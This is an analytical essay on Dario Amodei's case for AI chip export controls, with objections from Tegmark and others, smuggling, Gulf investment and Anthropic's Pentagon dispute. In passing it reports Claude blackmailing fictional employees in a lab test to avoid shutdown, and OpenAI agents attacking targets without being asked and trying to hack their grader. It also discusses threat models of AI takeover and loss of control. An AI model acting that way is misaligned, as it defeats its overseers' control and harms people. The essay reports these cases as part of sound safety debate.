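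Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows that progress too. A country short of chips would then find fewer algorithmic improvements of its own, though it could still copy other people's.

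Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run, and Amodei's "country of geniuses" is powerful largely because it consists of millions of copies. China could have a model nearly as good as the best American one but be able to run only a tenth as many copies. Amodei's choice between a unipolar and a bipolar world omits this case, which looks more likely than either on present evidence. Controls would still give the US a real advantage in this case, but China would have its own powerful AI and much less need for what the coalition offered.

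### Smuggling

Amodei did not expect the controls to stop every chip. In the DeepSeek essay, he says that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $10 billion is hard to hide, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. He thought DeepSeek's chips supported this view, since some were legal, some had arrived before a ban, and some had probably been smuggled.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At the $20,000 per chip implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek, 140,000 chips cost $2.8 billion. That is more than he thought would be easy to hide, but at 140,000 chips a year, smuggling in a million would take about seven years.

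Nvidia long disputed that chip smuggling was much of a problem. When Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". The next month Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he had never acknowledged this before.

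Huang blamed a supply chain in which the chips reach China through a "customers' customers' customer", and insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list because it got the impression that the company didn't want inspectors to open all its boxes, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. If one buyer did divert billions of dollars' worth of chips, Amodei's $10 billion ceiling would look much less reliable.

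Chinese companies don't need to smuggle chips if they can rent them. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### The law in December 2026

American policy has moved away from Amodei's position and may now be moving back. In early 2025 he wanted a ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales that April but allowed them again in July. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026, the same month Amodei published his North Korea comparison. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips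 remained banned from sale to China.

H200 sales were still legal with a licence in early December 2026, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the chip under these licences. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

Congress is close to writing stricter rules into law. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for controls that are "expanded, tightened, and coordinated" with allies, and called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing condemned it and two companion measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow,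 *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, agreed on December 3 to include them in the final package. Congress had not passed the package as of December 5.

Faisal describes what each bill would do:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
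- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China into a requirement for American permission.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

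Even together, these bills would give Amodei less than he wants. He says the US should "absolutely not" sell China chips, but the bills would still allow H200 licences, and 18 months is shorter than the few years' delay he hopes for. The MATCH Act targets chipmaking machines, which matters more in the long run because it slows the Chinese industry that Nvidia says the controls are helping to create. Nvidia's position has become unclear. It lobbied successfully against a similar bill in 2025, and at the hearing Banks accused Huang of now claiming to support OVERWATCH. Huang said he didn't recall the comment Banks was asking about.

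### Gulf money

Amodei has had to decide how far his distrust of autocracies should limit Anthropic's fundraising. In 2024 the company refused investment from Saudi Arabia. In July 2025 Wired published an internal memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators". He said he wasn't thrilled, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The region had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it.

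In the memo, Amodei was willing to take a purely financial investment but objected to building very large AI data centres in the Gulf, where a government could seize them. In "The Adolescence of Technology", he repeats the warning more mildly and says such data centres could help democracies compete with China if their own companies control them.

This is consistent with his case on chips, which was always about who has the means to build and run powerful AI. It is less consistent with his hope that abundance will weaken autocrats, since a successful Anthropic would make these autocrats richer. Amodei also recognised in the memo that potential investors in future rounds gain some "soft power" over a company, and his answer was to refuse if they asked for more. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi, helped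 lead the next one in February 2026.

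## The main objections and Amodei's replies

Amodei's case for chip controls assumes that the country leading in powerful AI will be better off. Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT works on AI safety, thinks the leader would lose as badly as everyone else. He argued this in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which attacks the entente strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace" and came out the same month.

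### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark calls the contest over AI a suicide race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he thinks both sides in this race lose massively if either one builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as a person. He argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the US races, China will almost certainly race too, each will cut corners on safety to get ahead, and the first to finish will have built something nobody can control. His argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, only on its arriving before anyone knows how to control it.

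Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argued that companies claiming to have a secret plan would have every reason to share it, because if they lost the race, they would be far better off if the winner's AGI were under control.

He wants countries to build "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals. He thinks it could deliver nearly everything people hope for from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and cheaper goods. Each country would set its own safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and developers would have to meet them before release. For AGI, he wants numerical guarantees like those for nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001% a year. Countries would not have to trust each other at the start, because each would adopt the standards for its own protection. The US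 and China could later align their rules and press other countries to follow.

Tegmark counts an AI as a tool only if people can control it, so regulators would still have the hard job of working out which systems qualify. A controllable assistant might also help someone build an uncontrollable one. The plan also depends on both governments believing that they can't control AGI, because if Beijing thought it could, it would have no selfish reason to stop.

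### Whether shared wealth is enough

Tegmark claims that tool AI would enrich both powers by a much greater factor than either could gain by dominating the planet. A state with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, can at most quadruple its output by taking everything. If AI makes every economy ten times larger, the same state gains tenfold without fighting.

But a state could get both growth and conquest. If a state with a quarter of the world economy took over a world that had grown tenfold, it would have 40 times what it has now. If the winner of a race gets all of that and the loser gets nothing, racing beats peaceful growth, on average, when the chance of winning and keeping control of the AI is above one in four. For two evenly matched rivals, that means the winner needs a better than even chance of controlling its AI. People who are already ten times richer would probably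 care much less about the next fourfold gain, which supports Tegmark's argument. Still, Tegmark's argument from prosperity depends mainly on his argument about control.

Amodei would also object that rivals want more than wealth. If both sides' economies grow tenfold, each faces an opponent ten times as rich as before, and an autocrat still has no guarantee of staying in power. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. A government that believed this would want to avoid being the side without powerful AI, even if it were prosperous.

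### The buffer and the odds

In the same essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stopped, others would build the technology nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them.

Amodei proposes to slow the autocracies by denying them chips. This would give democracies a buffer of perhaps a few years, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while still finishing comfortably first. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race between companies inside the democracies.

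The domestic part is essential, because no American company can use the national lead to work on safety while its American competitors use the same time to overtake it. The lead may also be small. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a six-month delay would use up nearly all of it, though the American lead in chips is larger.

Whether the race is worth running depends heavily on the odds of keeping control. Suppose people have a 70% chance of keeping control of powerful AI, and a 50% chance of ending up in lasting autocracy if they do. Lasting autocracy then has a 35% chance overall, slightly more than the 30% chance of losing control. If the chance of keeping control is only 20%, the chance of lasting autocracy falls to 10% and the chance of losing control rises to 80%. Someone who fully shares Amodei's opinion of dictators could therefore still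 side with Tegmark if they think people are unlikely to keep control.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the entente cuts the risk of autocracy from 0.5 to 0.2, but haste lowers the chance of keeping control by 0.1.

| Starting view and strategy | Chance of keeping control | Chance of autocracy if control is kept | Chance of avoiding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, no entente | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
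| Optimist, entente | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Pessimist, no entente | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Pessimist, entente | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The optimist and the pessimist expect the entente to do the same things, but only the optimist should join it. Even the pessimist should join if the buffer allowed enough care to raise the chance of keeping control of AI. Amodei claims it would, while Tegmark thinks the race would make that impossible.

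Amodei rejects the argument from first principles that AI will inevitably, or even probably, turn against people. He says this argument assumes an AI fixed on one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text. He still takes the risk seriously, and reports that Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees in a laboratory test when told they would shut it down.

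Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, says this misrepresents the people who are more worried than Amodei. Their argument doesn't depend on an AI having a single goal, because power is useful for almost any mixture of goals. Mowshowitz also resents the suggestion that some of them think in a "quasi-religious way", and finds "autonomy risks" a very polite name for AI taking over. He agrees with Amodei about export controls ("It really is this simple"), but thinks the adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

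His most damaging criticism is that Amodei imagines the country of geniuses staying at roughly genius level. Such a country would quickly build something much smarter, so any method of controlling the geniuses would also have to work on their successors. By September 2026, Amodei shared this worry.

### Amodei's shift on slowing down

In May 2026 Anthropic was still writing that America and its allies mainly needed to avoid squandering their advantage. Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Days earlier Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence, as Mok recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026).

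Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that for months OpenAI had trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and learned of this access only after the attack.

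Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

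Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the models of the time to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This explains why he wants more time, but not why China would slow down too. He still relies on the American lead to get that time.

In November, he again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He also wanted the US to work with China on safety while keeping the export controls. He went slightly further in December, saying that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination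 Among Major Powers* (2026). He has therefore dropped his January claim that substantially slowing AI is untenable, but he still doesn't accept that the race itself is the mistake.

Some evidence suggests that China's leaders might be willing to talk. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei noted in November. A hotline is much less than the restraint Tegmark hopes for. Even a frightened government might keep building AI, just as Amodei is frightened and still runs one of the leading AI companies.

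### The security dilemma

Even if people could control powerful AI perfectly, the entente might still cause a war. When one state arms to defend itself, others may see a threat and arm in response, which is known as the security dilemma. The American magazine Current Affairs replied to the January essay with *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The article criticizes Amodei for never discussing the dilemma and says the word "entente" ominously recalls the alliances of 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war.

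Current Affairs also argues that other countries should judge a state by whether it is aggressive, rather than by whether it is autocratic, as Amodei does. The magazine says autocracy mostly concerns the people who live under it, and notes that Amodei himself calls the Chinese people the most likely victims of their government's AI. Based on aggression, it considers the US much more dangerous than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after September 11 and the seizure of Venezuela's president.

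The distinction is good, and Amodei needs to answer it better than he has. But the article leaves out Taiwan, a democracy that Beijing says it may take by force. A government's past restraint is also only limited evidence of what it would do with an overwhelming advantage, and that applies equally to the US.

Amodei's candor makes the dilemma worse. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he considers the idea that nobody can accept any autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who read this would have trouble believing that the coalition's lead was defensive.

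A rival that feels threatened could also sabotage the entente instead of joining it or trying to overtake it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one of them dominance. They could begin with hacking and, if that failed, attack data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and see it as a form of deterrence, since no power would bid for dominance if it were sure that others would wreck the attempt. By this argument, a growing lead for the entente gives China more reason to sabotage it while China still can.

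### Runaway advantage and nuclear deterrence

Amodei's main reply is that holding back could be fatal, because only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against an enemy's drones and cyberattacks. Safety therefore requires at least a balance of power, he argues. He doubts that a balance would be stable, because the leading country could use self-improving AI to gain a permanent lead, and he wants to make sure that country isn't authoritarian. He would be unhappy even with a stable balance, because autocracies could still use their AI to crush dissent at home.

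One objection is that a country facing conquest by drones could deter the attacker by threatening nuclear retaliation. Amodei isn't confident that this would work against a country of geniuses. Powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or blind the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also take a country over through surveillance and propaganda, without ever clearly justifying a nuclear response. Even if the weapons still worked, the attacker might bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones.

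These are serious worries, but China has them too. If American AI might one day find China's submarines, China has a reason to build more missiles, put them on higher alert, or sabotage American data centres first. Amodei concedes in a footnote that differing views of how well deterrence works could destabilise nuclear relations, but he doesn't consider how China would see his coalition's lead.

Amodei has become more open to international cooperation on AI. In January he said he was generally sceptical of it, except on biological weapons, because even dictatorships don't want terrorists to have them. By November he was praising the hotline with China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* goes much further, proposing a United Nations process for verifying advanced AI and a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition that could certify the most dangerous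 systems and restrict them where necessary. Amodei's third step would allow something like this, but he wants democracies to keep their lead in the meantime.

### Abuse by the leaders themselves

The entente would give a few democracies, and the companies that supply them, more power than anyone has ever had. "Machines of Loving Grace" says little about what they might do with it at home. "The Adolescence of Technology" has a chapter on the subject, which begins with four dangerous tools. They are fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda, and AI that plans strategy, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck". He then ranks the actors he worries about:

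1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could get around the safeguards that keep its army and spies from turning on citizens.
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres, which they could seize from the companies that own them.
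4. AI companies, including his own. They lack the legitimacy and machinery of a state, but could use their products to brainwash enormous numbers of customers.

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He draws red lines against domestic mass surveillance and domestic mass propaganda. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic planning harder to judge, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His greatest fear there is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

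In June 2026, Amodei added some practical checks in "Policy on the AI Exponential". For example, a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. He also says that neither governments nor companies alone can safely be trusted with AI. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one kind of check.

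Mowshowitz finds it "curious" that Amodei, who runs an AI company, ranks AI companies last. Dave Karpf makes a similar point about the slowdown in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could also protect their lead. Amodei proposes outside evaluators and binding laws, which would be a good answer if Congress passed those laws.

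### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in 2026 tested whether the company would keep its limits on Claude's use when its own government opposed them. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that Anthropic was willing to let Claude help America fight its wars, but not to let Claude be used for mass spying on Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

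On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. Kelley reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and use another supplier, but couldn't order federal agencies to cut ties with the company or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

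Anthropic lost a separate, narrower case that it had brought in Washington. On September 25, the federal appeals court there upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The label therefore stands, at least under the law at issue in that case. Anthropic was considering its options at the time of the report.

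This episode reflects fairly well on Amodei, who gave up money and government favour to keep limits he had argued for in public, but less well on his strategy. The government that would lead his coalition wanted no limits beyond the law, and by his own account American law still permits a good deal of AI surveillance. That government can also buy AI from a company that sets fewer limits.
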